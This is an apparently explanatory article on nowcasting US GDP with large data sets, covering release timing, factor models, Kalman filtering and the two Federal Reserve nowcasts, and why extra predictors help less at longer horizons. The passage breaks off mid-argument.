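# Nowcasting with large data sets, and why extra variables help less in forecasts further ahead

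## What nowcasting is and how it differs from forecasting

Nowcasting means estimating the current state of an economy before the official figures exist. The target, or the quantity economists want to estimate, is usually growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a quarter. They estimate it from predictors such as factory output, retail sales, employment, company surveys and share prices, sometimes using hundreds at once. Many economists consider such a large set of predictors a good guide to the current quarter but a much poorer guide to later ones, though some test results contradict this.

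The word "nowcasting" combines "now" and "forecasting". Meteorologists used it first, to mean a detailed description of the current weather plus a forecast of up to six hours, according to the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research. In economics, the practice spread through central banks. In *Nowcasting with daily data*, Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2011) trace their type of model to a project the US Federal Reserve started in 2003, and list later versions at the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and several national central banks.

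### A figure that comes late and then changes

Economists have to estimate the present state of the economy because official GDP figures arrive late. GDP covers three months at a time, and statisticians then need several weeks to gather and process the data. Bańbura and colleagues put the delay at about a month in the United States and Britain, and at two or three weeks more in the euro area when they wrote. For the third quarter of 2026, which ran from July to September, the first official American figure came out on 29 October. A central banker setting interest rates in mid-September had official GDP growth for April to June but none for the quarter in progress.

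The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, put that first figure at 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Four weeks later it raised the figure to 4.3%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). These are annual rates, which show how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output grew by 1.1% over the quarter itself, the news agency IANS reported in *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). IANS attributed the revision mainly to investment, especially new price data for software, and to consumer spending. A third estimate is due on 23 December.

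The change was large but not extraordinary. BEA cut its estimate of growth for the fourth quarter of 2025 by 0.7 percentage points to 0.7%, and by November 2026 the estimate was 0.2%. It raised its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 by half a percentage point to 2.1%, and later to 2.5%. Its estimate for the second quarter was 1.5% in both July and August, then 2.2% from the end of September.

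### Forecast, nowcast, flash estimate, backcast

Castle, Hendry and Kitov (2013), in *Forecasting and Nowcasting Macroeconomic Variables*, classify estimates by their timing. A forecast is made before the period it covers begins, and a nowcast during that period. A flash estimate is made as the period ends or shortly afterwards, when some component figures are still missing. Forecasters also use the term "backcast" for an estimate of a quarter that has ended but has no official figure yet.

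A flash estimate and a backcast can be made on the same day for the same quarter, but they usually come from different sources. A statistical agency builds a flash estimate from the components it has and fills in the rest, whereas a backcast normally comes from an outsider's model. For example, on 10 October 2026, an outside estimate of growth in July to September was a backcast, one for October to December was a nowcast, and one for January to March 2027 was a forecast.

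The term is often used more loosely. Bańbura and colleagues also apply it to predictions of the very recent past and very near future. The stricter division is better for judging how useful a predictor is, because what anyone could have measured changes at each boundary.

The American advance estimate, the official number that nowcasters try to predict, is itself a flash estimate in this sense, because it is partly guesswork when it first appears. BEA's *Release Schedule* listed the full September trade figures for 4 November, six days after the agency had published third-quarter GDP. New data on hospitals and nursing homes also came in between the first and second estimates.

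### One quarter, date by date

Most predictors are monthly and come out sooner than GDP. Economists divide them into hard data, which measure activity such as output, sales or employment, and soft data, which are opinions and expectations from surveys. Soft data tend to come out first.

One of the earliest indicators for July 2026 was a survey of companies in the Chicago area. MNI's *Chicago Business Barometer™ (aka Chicago PMI)* (2025) lists the survey's release date as 31 July, the last day of the month it covered. The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), which surveys purchasing managers, followed with its manufacturing results on 3 August and its services results on 5 August.

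The first hard data for July came in the monthly jobs report, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics scheduled for 7 August (BLS, 2026). Its employment figures refer to the week containing the 12th of the month, so even this prompt report described the economy of almost four weeks earlier. The Census Bureau's calendar listed July retail sales for 14 August and housing starts for 18 August. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), also released on 18 August, showed growth of 0.2% in the output of factories, mines and utilities. July's durable goods orders followed on 26 August. The full trade figures for July didn't come out until 3 September, after the first surveys for August.

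The sequence was much the same in August and September. The table shows the figures a nowcaster had by the close of business on 30 September, the last day of the quarter, and the date each was released.

| Series | Type | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago business survey | Soft | 31 July | 28 August | 30 September |
| ISM manufacturing survey | Soft | 3 August | 1 September | Missing until 1 October |
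| Jobs report | Hard | 7 August | 4 September | Missing until 2 October |
| Retail sales | Hard | 14 August | 16 September | Missing until 15 October |
| Industrial production | Hard | 18 August | Mid-September | Missing until 16 October |
| Trade in goods and services | Hard | 3 September | Missing until 6 October | Missing until 4 November |
| GDP (one figure for the quarter) | Target | – | – | Missing until 29 October |

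Economists call the uneven border between filled and missing cells the ragged edge. One series in the table reaches September, four stop at August and one stops at July. An ordinary regression needs a value for every predictor in every period, so a nowcaster using one would have to discard the newest survey or wait for the slowest release. Nowcasters have better methods, such as the factor model, which estimates a common movement behind many series and works even when some entries are blank.

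Because of the ragged edge, a predictor's value also depends on what other data are out on the day of the estimate. Bańbura and colleagues report that surveys improve the estimate early in the quarter, when little else is available, and that their importance falls sharply once industrial production and other hard data come in.

Nowcasters also cannot count on data arriving on schedule. Castle and colleagues describe a "changing database problem", in which the missing items differ from one occasion to the next. In autumn 2025, an extreme case, a model that needed the same inputs on the same dates every quarter would have been of little use. After a federal government shutdown, BEA (2025) cancelled the advance estimate of third-quarter GDP and published its initial figure on 23 December, and the Census Bureau issued housing starts for both September and October on 9 January 2026.

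### What a forecaster cannot have

By 30 September 2026, the third quarter was almost over, and the Census Bureau had published estimates of retail sales for July and August. Much of that spending counts directly towards GDP, so the nowcaster's task was largely to add up existing figures and estimate the missing ones.

The same economist, asked on the same day about growth in the third quarter of 2027, would have had no retail sales figures, jobs report or survey for July 2027. Castle and colleagues call same-period observations a key difference between nowcasting and forecasting, since they "logically could never occur in a forecasting context". The forecaster can use today's values of the predictors, hoping they are still informative about a quarter a year away, or predict the predictors first, in which case any errors will carry over into the estimate of GDP.

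Today's data may still help forecast next year, because some of them concern the future. Building permits are issued before construction begins, companies report their expectations, and share prices depend on what investors think is coming. Bańbura and colleagues acknowledge that financial variables may help for this reason, but note that there was less empirical work on them. Determining how much such information improves forecasts further ahead requires both theory and tests.

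A nowcast made early in the quarter can also be much like a forecast. Between 1 and 30 July 2026, no series in the table had a figure for July, so someone making a nowcast on 10 July had hardly more information than a forecaster in late June. Anyone comparing the accuracy of nowcasts needs to know the day each was made, not just that it was for the current quarter.

### How to score an estimate

The horizon of an estimate is how many periods ahead of the current one it refers to. A nowcast has horizon zero. In the third quarter of 2026, an estimate for the fourth quarter has horizon one, and an estimate for the third quarter of 2027 has horizon four.

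To judge a method at a given horizon, researchers collect its estimates for many quarters and subtract each from the outcome. The usual summary is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE:

MSFE = [(y₁ − ŷ₁)² + (y₂ − ŷ₂)² + … + (yₙ − ŷₙ)²] / n

where y is the outcome, ŷ the estimate and n the number of quarters. Its square root, the RMSFE, is easier to read because it is in percentage points again. Lower is better for both, and researchers use the same names when the estimates are nowcasts.

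Whether an RMSFE of one point is good depends on how volatile growth was over the period, so researchers compare it with the RMSFE of a benchmark, a simple forecast that uses only the target's own past. One common benchmark is constant growth, which predicts the historical average every quarter. Another is an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values. In the example below, the outcomes are official US growth rates as of late November 2026, the benchmark is a constant 2.0%, and the nowcasts are invented.

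| Quarter | Outcome (%) | Benchmark (%) | Squared error | Nowcast (%) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.24 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 5.29 | 3.5 | 0.64 |
| MSFE | | | 2.21 | | 0.41 |
| RMSFE | | | 1.48 | | 0.64 |

The nowcasts have an RMSFE 57% below the benchmark's, which is equivalent to an MSFE 82% below it, so it is easy to overestimate the improvement when a paper reports MSFE. Squaring also gives large errors much more weight. The third quarter of 2026 alone accounts for 60% of the benchmark's total squared error, so in a short test one or two volatile quarters can determine which method scores better.

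The measured error of a nowcast also depends on which estimate of GDP is treated as the outcome. On 26 August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow model gave a nowcast of 4.6% for third-quarter GDP growth (*Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent Wed, 26 Aug 2026*, 2026). That same nowcast was 1.2 percentage points higher than the advance estimate but 0.3 points higher than the second estimate, because the GDP estimate had been revised.

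Economists use the word vintage for the data as they stood on a given date. Predictors have vintages too. The Federal Reserve estimated growth in industrial production for June 2026 at 0.1% on 17 July, then at 0.3% in August, and at 0.2% by October. It has about 78% of the source data, measured by value added, when it makes its first estimate for a month, and 98% by the fifth month. A researcher who uses today's series to test what a model would have predicted in July is therefore giving the model data that were not available then.

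Researchers can avoid this problem by using old vintages of the data, which some agencies keep. The original figures in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), for example, remain available in a data archive after later releases replace them. A complete set of vintages can be hard to obtain for a large collection of predictors, so many researchers use a pseudo-real-time test, in which they copy the publication delays but use revised figures. This probably makes hard data, which statisticians revise, look more useful relative to surveys, which they mostly leave unrevised. It may also improve the measured accuracy of nowcasts more than that of long forecasts, because nowcasts rely most on the newest numbers, which are the most subject to revision. If so, such tests somewhat exaggerate the contrast between horizons.

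Bańbura and colleagues concluded from the studies available in 2011 that forecasters beat constant growth by a substantial margin only at very short horizons, above all in the current quarter. Because this compares whole forecasts with a benchmark, it doesn't show how many predictors the good nowcasts needed. In the same paper, they say the main reason to use many series is to be able to interpret each release, not necessarily to improve accuracy. The two things to measure are therefore how much each added variable reduces the error at horizon zero and how much it reduces the error further ahead.

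## How models turn many data releases into one estimate

An ordinary regression can't use hundreds of predictors, because GDP doesn't have a long enough history. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) uses about 200 monthly American series starting in January 1982, but there were only 92 quarterly GDP figures from then to the end of 2004. A regression of GDP growth on every series would have 200 unknown coefficients and 92 observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would match past growth exactly, each with a different nowcast. With 80 series the answer is usually unique, but the regression would still have nearly as many coefficients as observations and would mostly fit chance patterns in the data. Economists call this problem the curse of dimensionality.

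Every remedy restricts the coefficients in some way. The most common one in nowcasting relies on economic series moving together. Output, orders and employment all tend to fall in a recession, so 200 series contain far fewer than 200 separate pieces of information.

### The dynamic factor model

A dynamic factor model splits each monthly series into a part it shares with other series and a part of its own:

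xᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢ₁f₁ₜ + … + λᵢᵣfᵣₜ + eᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is series i in month t, usually a growth rate, and μᵢ is its average. The r factors, written f, are unobserved movements that the series have in common. Each loading λ measures how strongly the series responds to one factor. The last term, the idiosyncratic part, covers whatever moves this series alone, such as a strike in one industry or a sampling error.

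Another equation, the transition equation, moves the factors through time:

Fₜ = A Fₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Fₜ is the list of all r factors, A is a grid of coefficients that determines how much of last month's values carries over, and uₜ is the new shock. With a single factor this is just fₜ = a fₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where a lies between −1 and 1 so that old shocks die out. Finally, a regression links GDP growth to the factors, converted to quarterly values:

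y = α + β₁f₁ + … + βᵣfᵣ + error

Giannone and colleagues used two factors, so their GDP equation had three coefficients instead of 201. The model still has 400 loadings, but each series' monthly history is enough to estimate its two loadings, and adding a series does not lengthen the GDP equation. To use so few coefficients, they had to assume that GDP growth doesn't depend on the part of any predictor that the factors don't explain. This assumption can fail when one large component of GDP, such as inventories, moves independently of the rest.

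To link monthly data to quarterly growth, Banbura, Giannone and colleagues (2012), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, approximate a quarter's growth from five monthly growth rates, with weights in the ratio 1:2:3:2:1. For the third quarter, May has weight 1, June 2, July 3, August 2 and September 1. May and June, which fall before the quarter begins, have a third of the total weight, and adding July brings the share to two thirds. A nowcaster in early July with good data for May and June therefore already has some of the information needed to estimate third-quarter growth.

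The factors and loadings can't be observed, so both must be estimated from the data. The older method begins with principal components. The first principal component is the weighted average of the standardised series that accounts for as much of their total variation as possible. The second does the same for the variation that remains. This calculation requires a table with no gaps, so Giannone and colleagues cut the data off at the last date that every series covered. They then regressed each series on the components to get its loadings, and the components on their own past values to get A. In a second step, they re-estimated the factors from the full data set, including the ragged edge, using the Kalman smoother, which is related to the filter described below.

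Maximum likelihood, the newer method, is a search for the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In practice, forecasters repeat the two steps until the results stop changing, each time allowing for the uncertainty about the factors. Banbura and colleagues prefer this method because it is more efficient in small systems and works with gaps anywhere in the data, including series that started late.

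Both methods assume that the idiosyncratic parts of the series are unrelated to each other, which is plainly false for two surveys of manufacturers, for example. The error matters less as the number of series grows, because idiosyncratic movements tend to cancel out in an average while common ones don't. Banbura and colleagues cite simulations in which a handful of series was enough for substantial robustness, so going from 20 series to 200 may add little to the estimate of the factor.

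### The Kalman filter at the ragged edge

The Kalman filter updates an estimate of something unobserved, here the factors, each time a new measurement arrives. In the earlier table for 30 September 2026, the August trade figure was missing and only the Chicago survey had a September value. The filter estimates the August factor from the series already released, then uses it to fill in the August trade figure. For September, it predicts the factor from the transition equation and adjusts that prediction using the one survey.

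The example below has one factor and one release, industrial production. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity this month's factor stands for the whole quarter.

1. **Predict the factor.** The transition equation, with any data already published, gives 0.2. The variance of this estimate, P, is 0.8.
2. **Predict the missing figure.** Production has an average of 0.1 and a loading of 0.5, so the prediction is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.
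3. **Compare it with the release.** The published figure is −0.3, which is 0.5 below the prediction.
4. **Update the factor.** The filter multiplies the surprise by a number called the gain, K = λP / (λ²P + ψ), where ψ is the variance of the idiosyncratic part. With ψ = 0.3, K is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The factor falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2, and its variance drops to 0.48.
5. **Update GDP.** If α is 1.9 and β is 0.5, the nowcast was 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.0%. It is now 1.8%.

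The gain depends on how noisy the series is compared with how uncertain the factor was. A series with large movements of its own has a high ψ and changes the estimate little. Giannone and colleagues handle blank cells by setting ψ to infinity for any figure that isn't out yet, which makes the gain zero.

The Kalman filter works forwards, estimating each month using only data up to that month. The Kalman smoother then works backwards, so a September figure can also improve the estimate for August.

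### Why a bad figure can leave the nowcast unchanged

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one formula for the change in a nowcast when new data come out:

new nowcast − old nowcast = w₁ × news₁ + w₂ × news₂ + …

News is the published figure minus the model's prediction of it, and w is the weight of that series in the GDP nowcast. In the example, the news is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5 and w is β × K = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the nowcast falls by 0.2. If the model had predicted −0.3, the figure would not have changed the nowcast.

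A predictor also gets less weight once similar data are out. Suppose a second series arrives straight after production, with the same loading and the same amount of independent noise. The factor's variance is now 0.48 instead of 0.8, so the gain is 0.57 and the weight is 0.29. Giannone and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two releases are perfectly collinear and the later one adds no information. Ranking predictors by their correlation with GDP ignores this overlap.

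In their 2011 paper, Bańbura and colleagues used the formula to follow a model's estimates of US growth in the fourth quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The forecast stayed fairly flat from July 2008 until the employment report lowered it in early September. August industrial production, published in mid-September, took it below zero. September industrial production, published in October, caused the largest revision.

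The formula leaves out revisions to old data and changes in the model's parameters, which also move published nowcasts. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, measured both effects in a reconstruction of that model's past estimates. Together, revisions and parameter changes accounted for about 16% of the movement in 2017–2019 and 24% in 2021–2022.

### Bridge equations, MIDAS, Bayesian VARs and automatic selection

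Central banks were nowcasting long before they had factor models, mostly with bridge equations. A bridge equation regresses quarterly GDP growth, or one component of it, on a monthly predictor converted to quarterly values. If retail sales figures are out for July and August, the nowcaster forecasts September with a separate model, often an autoregression, then computes the quarter's growth in sales and puts it into the equation. To use many predictors, nowcasters usually run many small equations and average the results.

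Mixed-data sampling, or MIDAS, skips the conversion and regresses quarterly GDP directly on monthly values. Giving each month its own coefficient would quickly create too many to estimate from the available observations, so a single formula sets the weights for all the months. In one common version, the weight on the mth most recent month is proportional to exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²), which has only two parameters regardless of the number of months. With θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = −0.1 and six months of data, the newest month has 39% of the weight and the oldest 1%. The regression uses whichever months are available at the time, so the nowcaster has to estimate it again when the pattern of available data changes.

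A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. It is flexible but needs many coefficients. With 35 variables and four lags of each, there are 4,900, plus constants. A Bayesian VAR keeps them all but starts from a prior assumption, typically that most are close to zero and that distant lags matter least. The estimates move away from this assumption only as far as the data justify. A Bayesian VAR can treat quarterly series as monthly ones with missing values and fill the gaps with the Kalman filter. Alternatively, each monthly series can enter a quarterly model as three series, one for each month of the quarter.

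Automatic selection keeps a few predictors and drops the rest. The widely used lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Other algorithms test predictors in blocks and remove those that are statistically insignificant. Testing in blocks lets them start with more candidates than observations. Some irrelevant variables will pass these tests by chance, about two out of 200 at a 1% significance level. When predictors are close substitutes, a small change in the data can also change which one is selected.

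The methods differ in whether and how they forecast missing predictors. A bridge equation needs a forecast from another model. A VAR forecasts the predictors and GDP in the same system. A factor model can forecast the predictors, and must do so to calculate news, but it only has to forecast the factors to forecast GDP. MIDAS doesn't need forecasts of the predictors. Whether an automatically selected equation needs them depends on whether it uses same-period or earlier values of the chosen variables.

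These differences grow with the horizon. On 30 September 2026, someone using a bridge equation to forecast growth in the third quarter of 2027 would have needed thirteen monthly forecasts of retail sales, from September 2026 to September 2027. A VAR would produce an iterated forecast by applying its one-month step repeatedly. A MIDAS regression could produce a direct forecast by relating growth a year ahead to the data already available. This avoids accumulating errors in the predictors, but it relies on whatever connection exists between the current month's figures and growth four quarters later.

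### What a factor model does after the last release

Beyond the last month with data, there are no observations to compare with a factor model's predictions, so the gain is zero. The filter then repeats the first step of the example, applying the transition equation once for each month ahead. With one factor, the forecast of the factor h months ahead is aʰ times its latest estimate. Since a is less than one in absolute value, this forecast shrinks towards the factor's average of zero as h increases, and the forecast of GDP growth moves towards average growth, α.

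The speed depends on how persistent the factor is. In October 2025, the equation for the factor in the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow was

fₜ₊₁ = 0.22fₜ − 0.10fₜ₋₁ + 0.08fₜ₋₂ + uₜ₊₁

according to Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*. The table compares it with an invented factor that keeps 90% of its value each month. Both start one standard deviation above average, GDPNow's for three months running.

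| Months after the last data | Factor with a = 0.9 | GDPNow's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

GDPNow's factor returns close to its average within two months. That does little harm in a model meant for the current quarter, but it would make the factor almost useless for predicting the following year. The pandemic may partly explain the low coefficients. The first coefficient was 0.39 in March 2020, and Higgins notes a large change during the pandemic.

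Extra predictors can improve only the starting value in a model like this. If a new survey changes the estimate of today's factor by 0.2, the forecast of GDP growth a year ahead changes by about 0.03 percentage points, even with the persistent factor and the β of 0.5 used earlier.

In a model with several factors, if one factor tends to lead another, the forecast can move away from the average for a few months before returning. A series such as building permits could therefore help at longer horizons, provided the estimated coefficients in A capture the lead.

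### Two Federal Reserve designs

The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Atlanta both publish a nowcast of US growth, but they use factors in quite different ways. New York's Staff Nowcast is entirely a factor model. The bank launched it in April 2016, suspended it in September 2021 after the pandemic's extreme data made it hard to estimate, and released a new version in September 2023, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog.

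The new version uses 35 series, including GDP, with data starting in 1985. Every series loads on a global factor. Surveys also load on a "soft" factor, labour market series load on a labour factor, and prices and other series in current dollars load on a nominal factor. A fifth factor operates only from March to September 2020, to absorb the common movements specific to the pandemic. Almuzara and colleagues re-estimate the parameters each quarter using Bayesian methods, and the bank updates the nowcast every Friday.

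The model also has a slowly changing trend in GDP growth, so its forecasts drift towards the current trend rather than the average since 1985. This suits an economy whose long-run growth has declined, as Almuzara and colleagues estimate has happened in America.

They also allow the size of typical shocks to change over time, and allow single shocks to be two to five times the usual size. In the worked example, treating the production figure as an outlier three times the normal size would raise ψ from 0.3 to 2.7. The gain would fall from 0.8 to 0.14, and the nowcast would drop by 0.03 points instead of 0.2.

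This protection has limits. When Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have produced in 2020, the April employment data pushed the second-quarter nowcast down to −143.1% at an annual rate, before later releases and revised outlier settings brought it back to around −36%. Output can't fall by more than 100%, but a linear model doesn't include that constraint.

GDPNow, created by Higgins (2014), imitates the way BEA builds its GDP estimate. It divides GDP into 13 components, such as consumer spending on services and residential investment. A factor extracted from monthly series helps to forecast the source data that are still missing. Bridge equations then use the source data to estimate each component, and BEA's weighting formula combines the components into one GDP estimate.

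Investment in business structures, excluding mines and wells, shows how the steps fit together. In early October 2025, Higgins had construction spending data for July and forecast August and September from the factor and the series' own past values. These figures implied that real spending would fall at an annual rate of 6.8% over the quarter. The bridge equation, 0.95 + 0.97 × spending growth, converted this into a forecast of −5.6% for investment growth. The coefficient of 0.97 is close to one because BEA estimates this investment from almost the same data, so the equation largely reproduces BEA's calculation.

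Some components have no such close match. For these, GDPNow averages the bridge forecast with one from a Bayesian VAR, which uses only past quarterly values of the 13 components. Past accuracy determines the weights, which shift as monthly data come in. For goods exports, the bridge forecast had 12% of the weight on 31 July 2025, when the quarter's data had barely begun to appear, and 100% by 3 October. For structures, the bridge forecast's weight rose from 21% to 88%. For federal spending, where the monthly data are a weaker guide, it reached only 38%.

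Nobody adjusts GDPNow's estimates by hand. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page says the bank does not change the model's code until the BEA has published its first GDP estimate for the quarter. Unusual events can make this policy hard to keep, as in early 2025, when gold imports distorted the model's estimate of net exports. The bank showed a second version that excluded gold alongside the original for most of April and made it the standard version on April 30, according to the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025).

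A trade report published on 4 September 2025 showed a surge in July imports, which affected the two models differently. Imports tend to rise when the economy is strong, so the surge slightly raised the New York model's nowcast. The national accounts subtract imports from GDP, however, and GDPNow cut the contribution of net exports by more than 0.4 percentage points. Its headline figure stayed at 3.0% because consumer spending and equipment investment offset the cut.

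Each response captures something the other misses. O'Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, propose combining the two responses in a factor model that also predicts the components of GDP.

Higgins thinks GDPNow's method probably becomes more useful as the release date gets closer, but says it might do worse than seemingly simple methods for longer-run forecasts. GDPNow's main strength is reproducing BEA's calculations, and there are no source data to put into them for a quarter that hasn't started.

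## Theory for a stable economy: why current data lose value with distance

The lack of data on later quarters would limit long forecasts even in a stable economy, where every series keeps the same long-run average and the relationships between series never change. Real economies aren't that stable, but in this simple case forecasters can calculate how quickly today's data lose their value when nothing unusual happens.

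### Part of the quarter has already happened

Growth in the third quarter compares average output in July, August and September with average output in April, May and June. July's output differs from April's by the growth of May, June and July. August's differs from May's by the growth of June, July and August, and September's from June's by the growth of July, August and September. Averaging these three differences gives

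quarterly growth ≈ ⅓ May + ⅔ June + July + ⅔ August + ⅓ September

In a factor model, the weights 1:2:3:2:1 link monthly series to quarterly GDP. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) uses them to estimate monthly growth in four countries. The weights are approximate because they are derived by treating the quarter's output as a geometric average of the three months rather than an arithmetic one.

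Suppose that monthly growth is independent across months, has constant variance, and is known as soon as the month ends. Each month's contribution to the variance of quarterly growth is then proportional to its squared weight, so the five months contribute 1/19, 4/19, 9/19, 4/19 and 1/19. The table shows, for each of three quarters, how much of the variance of growth a forecaster would already know at the end of each month.

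| End of | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026 | First quarter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| July | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| August | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| September | 100% | 26% | 0% |

July accounts for 47% of the variance of third-quarter growth and September for only 5%, so it matters little that most hard data for September come out in October. Throughout the current quarter, the forecaster knows nothing about growth two quarters ahead.

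Real nowcasters know less than this because the United States has no official monthly GDP, and retail sales and industrial production measure it imperfectly and with a delay. Current data would lose value with distance even if monthly growth were not independent. If it kept half its value from one month to the next, the forecaster would know 54% of the third quarter's variance at its start and 87% after July. At the end of September, the forecaster would still know only about 1% of the variance for the first quarter of 2027.

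The definition of growth matters much more. Growth over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2027 includes the spring and summer of 2026. If growth in each month is independent of growth in the others, a forecaster at the end of September 2026 can already account for 59% of the variance of this annual figure, but none of the variance of growth in the first quarter of 2027 alone. A forecast of annual growth can look accurate several quarters ahead because much of the year it covers is already over.

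### Forecasting the predictor first

Most predictors are not pieces of GDP but series that move with it. A small model shows what happens to their value. Let the target y be the sum of one predictor and some noise, and let the predictor keep 0.6 of its value each quarter:

yₜ = xₜ + noiseₜ

xₜ = 0.6xₜ₋₁ + shockₜ

Both x and the noise have an average of zero and a variance of 1, so y has a variance of 2. The shocks need a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 to keep the variance of x at 1.

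A forecaster who ignores x predicts the average every time, with an MSFE of 2. A nowcaster who has x for the target quarter predicts that y will equal x. The only remaining error is the noise, so the MSFE falls to 1.

One quarter ahead, the forecaster has today's x but not the next one. The best guess is 0.6 times today's value, which misses by the coming shock. The MSFE is 0.64 for the shock plus 1 for the noise, or 1.64. Two quarters ahead, there are two shocks to miss. The earlier one has faded to 0.6 of its size, so its variance is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, and the MSFE is 0.23 + 0.64 + 1 = 1.87. In general,

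MSFE at horizon h = 2 − 0.36ʰ

At four quarters it is 1.98. In terms of RMSFE, knowing today's x improves a forecast for a year ahead from 1.414 to 1.408.

The accuracy gained from knowing x fades faster than x itself because the gain is measured in squared error. After four quarters, 13% of today's x remains on average, but knowing x removes only 1.7% as much squared error as it would in a nowcast. A persistence of 0.6 per quarter is also fairly high. It equals about 0.84 per month, whereas the factor in GDPNow returned close to its average within two months.

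These figures assume that the forecaster shrinks x towards its average at the right speed. A forecaster who assumes that x will stay at its current value gets an MSFE of 1.80 one quarter ahead, 2.28 two quarters ahead and 2.74 four quarters ahead. From the second quarter on, this is worse than ignoring x. Buying a forecast of x may not help either. Ashley (1983), in *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, gives an example in which the commercially available forecasts of the predictors were too inaccurate to help.

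### Every estimated coefficient adds error

So far the forecaster has known the true coefficients. In practice they have to come from a limited history, and each estimate adds some error of its own. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, derives an approximation for a regression with k estimated coefficients and T observations:

MSFE ≈ σ² × (1 + k/T)

where σ² is the MSFE with the true coefficients. With 100 observations, which is 25 years of quarterly data, one extra coefficient raises the MSFE by about 1%. For a forecast four quarters ahead in the example, that is 1% of 1.98, or about 0.02. Knowing today's x saves only 0.017, so including it makes the forecast slightly worse.

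The table compares how much x reduces the forecast error at each horizon with how much estimating its coefficients adds to that error. The direct forecast regresses future y on today's x. The iterated forecast estimates how y depends on x in the same quarter and how x depends on its value in the previous quarter, then applies the second equation repeatedly to project x forward.

| Quarters ahead | MSFE with true coefficients | Saving from x | Cost of estimation, direct | Cost of estimation, iterated |
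|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.360 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.87 | 0.130 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

In a nowcast, including x reduces the forecast error by a hundred times as much as estimating its coefficient increases it. Four quarters ahead, including x makes a direct regression forecast less accurate and an iterated forecast more accurate, but both effects are too small to matter to anyone using the forecast.

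Estimation error becomes a serious problem when there are many predictors. Twenty extra coefficients in a direct regression four quarters ahead would add about 0.4 to an MSFE of around 2. To offset this, the predictors would together have to explain about a fifth of the variation in growth a year later. Factor models avoid most of this added error.

Hendry doesn't think estimation error is the main problem in forecasting. The error shrinks as the history gets longer, and in simulations, leaving out weak variables helped only a little. In the simplest autoregression, though, an estimated coefficient improves the forecast only if its t-value exceeds the number of periods ahead. Hendry also shows that a weighted average of the forecasts with and without the coefficient can beat both. In the example, the ideal weight on a direct forecast four quarters ahead would be a little under half, which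 would turn the small loss into a gain of less than 0.01. Bayesian methods and other forms of shrinkage work on the same principle, although nobody knows the ideal weights in advance.

### Why a direct forecast doesn't escape the decay

Direct forecasts don't require forecasting x, which is a big practical advantage with hundreds of predictors. Pesaran and Smith (2024), in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*, consider iterating infeasible when there are too many predictors, because each would need its own forecast.

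But a direct forecast doesn't make x any more informative about next year. In the example, substituting the equation for x into the equation for y four times gives

yₜ₊₄ = 0.6⁴xₜ + error = 0.13xₜ + error

The direct regression estimates the coefficient of 0.13 without using the 0.6, but the coefficient is small because x fades. Pesaran and Smith show more generally that if all the variables follow a VAR with one lag, the coefficients of a direct forecast h periods ahead are one row of the h-th power of the VAR's coefficient matrix. With the true coefficients, both methods give the same forecast, with an MSFE of 1.98.

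The two methods differ in how precisely they estimate that 0.13. With 100 observations, a forecaster who iterates can estimate the 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.08, which implies a standard error of about 0.07 for the forecast coefficient. The direct estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, larger than the coefficient itself. This is higher than the simple formula suggests because year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters miss many of the same shocks. Their errors are therefore correlated, and 100 observations contain less information than usual. Allowing for this raises the direct method's loss of accuracy at four quarters from 0.02 to about 0.03.

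In *Targeted Local Projections*, Nemtyrev and Boldea (2026) describe the same contrast in research on how shocks such as interest-rate changes affect the economy. Direct estimates can become less precise at longer horizons because shocks accumulate in the regression's error. Iterated estimates eventually become more precise because they raise coefficients below one to higher powers, which brings any estimate close to zero. They propose a weighted average of the two, with a different weight at each horizon.

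What a direct forecast does offer is protection against a badly specified model. Suppose growth depends only on growth two quarters earlier:

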